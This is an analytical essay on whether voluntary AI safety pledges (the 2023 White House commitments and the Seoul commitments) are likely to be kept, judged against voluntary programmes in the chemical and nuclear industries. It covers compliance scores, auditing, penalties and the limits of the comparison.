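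Broader reviews are not much more encouraging. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade-press report, Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes and found disappointing results, apparently linked to weak goals. A review of case studies in the magazine Resources (2007) concluded that voluntary efforts can be useful but are hard to argue for where the aim is a major change in behaviour.

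### The White House commitments

The closest comparison within AI is the eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023, on subjects including red-teaming, security, watermarking and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers each for all sixteen signatories, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

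The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average, ranging from 13 for Apple to 83 for OpenAI. Scores varied just as much between promises. All sixteen had reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every risk that the commitments name, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights.

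These scores measure disclosure, so a company may get a zero for something it does but has not disclosed. The scores can also overstate what a company does. Several companies earned full marks for watermarking audio and images because they had no models that make either. Two scorers working separately agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and had to discuss the rest, partly because the commitments are vague. It is hard to say, for example, what would count as failing to "advance privacy".

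There is also no measurement from before the pledge. The 53 per cent is the share of the text that companies could be seen to follow, and some of them would have done much of it without signing.

Seven companies that made the White House commitments had no safety framework when they later joined the Seoul pledge. The table compares their records on both. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before any of the seven had published a framework, so the frameworks cannot have raised the companies' scores.

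| Company | White House score | Elements in its safety framework, out of METR's nine | Dangerous-capability tests reported since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 73% | 9 | In part |
| Amazon | 67% | 8 | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | 9 | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | No framework | None known |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 5 | None known |
| Cohere | 43% | 4 | None known |
| Inflection | 37% | No framework | None known |

The companies that did best on the White House pledge also did best on the Seoul pledge. The simplest explanation is that some companies have the staff, money and inclination to keep pledges of any kind, and others do not. This is a reason to be careful about crediting the Seoul pledge with the difference between Amazon and Cohere. The Seoul pledge may still have had an effect, since the White House pledge alone had not led even the top three companies to publish a framework.

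Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and other companies averaged 41 per cent. Wang and colleagues also report that Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, which makes it even harder to separate the Forum's influence from the pledge's.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring, so lack of time is a weak explanation for the lower scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business was already closer to what the commitments asked for. As a pledge spreads to more companies, it will probably reach less willing ones, and its average result will fall.

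### What goes with follow-through

King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes face pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, and have an impartial check on compliance and a forum for changing the rules. Darnall adds specific and challenging goals to the list. These points and the cases above suggest five things to look for in a pledge. The table applies them to Responsible Care before it had auditors, to 33/50, and to the two things one might want from the Seoul commitments.

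| | Responsible Care | 33/50 | Seoul: publish a framework | Seoul: run tests and report them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable promise | No | Yes for the country; companies chose their own goals | Yes | No |
| Deadline | None | 1992 and 1995 | February 2025 | None |
| Named checker | None; members assessed themselves | None, but releases were public by law | None | None |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | None | None | None |
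| Buyer who cares | Probably few | Some, through green marketing | Perhaps some business customers | Perhaps for cyber tests |

Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, though people may argue about borderline cases such as Samsung's. Counting tests is much harder, because each company chooses which tests to run, how hard to try and how much to reveal. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state what evidence would show that a company has met it, but the Seoul text does not do this for testing.

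Six companies published a framework or a draft of one in the month of the Seoul deadline. Testing had no deadline, and companies have published their test reports when they were ready. Amazon's took five months and Meta's took more than a year. Five of the nine late adopters seem to have published no test reports.

Neither host government took on the job of checking whether companies kept the Seoul commitments, and Wang and colleagues describe the same gap in the White House commitments. They suggest that each signatory publish a report after six months on what it has done to meet each commitment. That would help, but companies tend to judge their own compliance generously. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the White House commitment on sharing information with other companies and governments by releasing material to the public. The scorers counted that material towards public reporting,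 but not towards information sharing.

Responsible Care suggests that auditors also have to look at results. For AI, that means reading the transcripts, checking whether filters were on during the test, and judging whether the testers tried hard enough. METR did some of this for Amazon. Auditors who only confirm that a company has a testing procedure would probably achieve as little as the chemical industry's auditors did.

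The best example of a voluntary programme with a penalty comes from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body backed by a government regulator, assesses American plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the programme highly successful, and they suspect that enforceable sanctions were the reason. They add that nuclear power had fewer companies and less economic competition than the chemical industry.

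No signatory of the Seoul commitments faced anything similar in February 2025. The EU's AI Office now comes closest to the nuclear regulator's role.

A penalty can be a testing requirement rather than a fine. In the late 1990s the EPA asked chemical companies to volunteer basic health and environmental data on widely used chemicals, and said it would require testing of any chemical that no company had sponsored by 1 December 1999. Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* reports that more than 190 companies had volunteered for over 1,100 chemicals while sign-ups were still open. Sign-ups are only weak evidence that companies went on to finish the tests. But the same design would have suited the Seoul commitments, which also cover testing. Britain and South Korea could have announced that they would seek powers to test the models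 of any signatory that had not reported its own tests by a set date. Some companies might have refused to sign on those terms.

A company in the 33/50 programme could tell environmentally minded customers that it was cutting toxic waste. Dangerous-capability tests are harder to use in marketing. A bank that uses a chatbot wants to know that the chatbot will not leak data or discriminate against borrowers. It gains nothing in particular from learning that the chatbot could not help a terrorist make a pathogen, since most of that harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Hacking is a partial exception, because a business customer can easily imagine being the victim. This may be why Microsoft reported cyber tests, but no CBRN tests, for a model it sells to security teams.

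Publishing a framework clearly meets two of the five conditions, while running and reporting tests clearly meets none, so one would expect a fair number of published frameworks and far fewer test reports.

### Setting a target and meeting one

How well a pledge seems to have worked depends on which result one measures. Responsible Care is an extreme case, because every member of the trade association had to adopt the codes, making adoption 100 per cent, yet members did no better than non-members on pollution.

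Publishing a safety framework is similar to adopting the codes or setting an emissions target. It takes some senior staff time and perhaps a few weeks of argument with lawyers, and the company can announce the result immediately. Running tests is closer to cutting emissions. The company has to pay for experts and studies and delay a launch if the tests are slow, and it may find a problem that it then has to fix. Khanna and Damon found that joining 33/50 lowered firms' return on investment in the short run, which suggests that participants were spending substantial amounts of money.

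Sixteen companies joined the Seoul commitments without a framework. Eight of them then published one, four have reported at least some dangerous-capability tests, and two, Amazon and Meta, have compared the results with their own thresholds. The pledge's success rate is therefore 50, 25 or 13 per cent, depending on whether success means publishing a framework, reporting tests or comparing the results with thresholds.

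Even the last figure measures effort rather than safety. The equivalent of lower toxic releases would be a lower chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. Nobody has yet tested the Seoul commitments by the standard that King and Lenox applied to the chemical industry.

A published target can still be useful. xAI had published its capability thresholds in a draft, and without that draft, outsiders would not have noticed that it later dropped them. METR could review Amazon's results against three written thresholds. The pollution studies give reason not to assume that the later steps follow automatically.

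The record of voluntary programmes in other industries should also affect how much testing one credits to the pledge. By the estimate in the previous section, the pledge probably caused about five of the eight frameworks. That is a better result than most of those programmes achieved, but writing a framework is the easier step, and a deadline was enough to get several companies to do it. For the tests, the record suggests starting with a low estimate of the pledge's effect and raising it only where there is specific evidence, as there is for Amazon's tests of automated AI research.

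### Where the comparison fails

The most serious problem is the small number of companies. King and Lenox had ten years of data on about 1,500 firms, while the Seoul commitments have twenty signatories. If the sixteen that started without a framework were a random sample, eight successes would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 25 to 75 per cent. One more company publishing would change the result by six percentage points. No statistical method can separate the effects of money, industry membership, home country and the pledge itself with so few cases.

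The Seoul commitments also have almost no comparison group. Thousands of chemical plants stayed outside Responsible Care, but only a handful of companies able to build a frontier model did not sign, and several of those are Chinese companies working under different rules.

The data on AI companies are also worse, because American plants had to report their releases by law, whereas AI companies mostly choose what to report. Vidovic and Khanna cite research showing that companies reported greenhouse gas reductions selectively when disclosure was voluntary, and they expect the same bias for other pollutants. There is no obvious reason why AI test results would be free of it.

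A pledge may be easier to keep when few companies sign it. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that cooperation is more likely in small groups, where one or two members may care enough about the result to carry most of the burden. In this respect the twenty AI companies look more like the nuclear operators than the chemical industry, and outsiders can track each one. But the nuclear operators were partly shielded from competition, while AI companies are racing each other to release better models.

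The harms also differ. If half the companies in a pollution programme keep their promise, the programme delivers roughly half the benefit, since every tonne of toxic waste avoided does some good. With AI, even if nineteen companies are careful, a single untested model from another might do most of the damage, particularly if anyone can download it. The same rate of compliance could therefore prevent much less harm than it did for chemicals.
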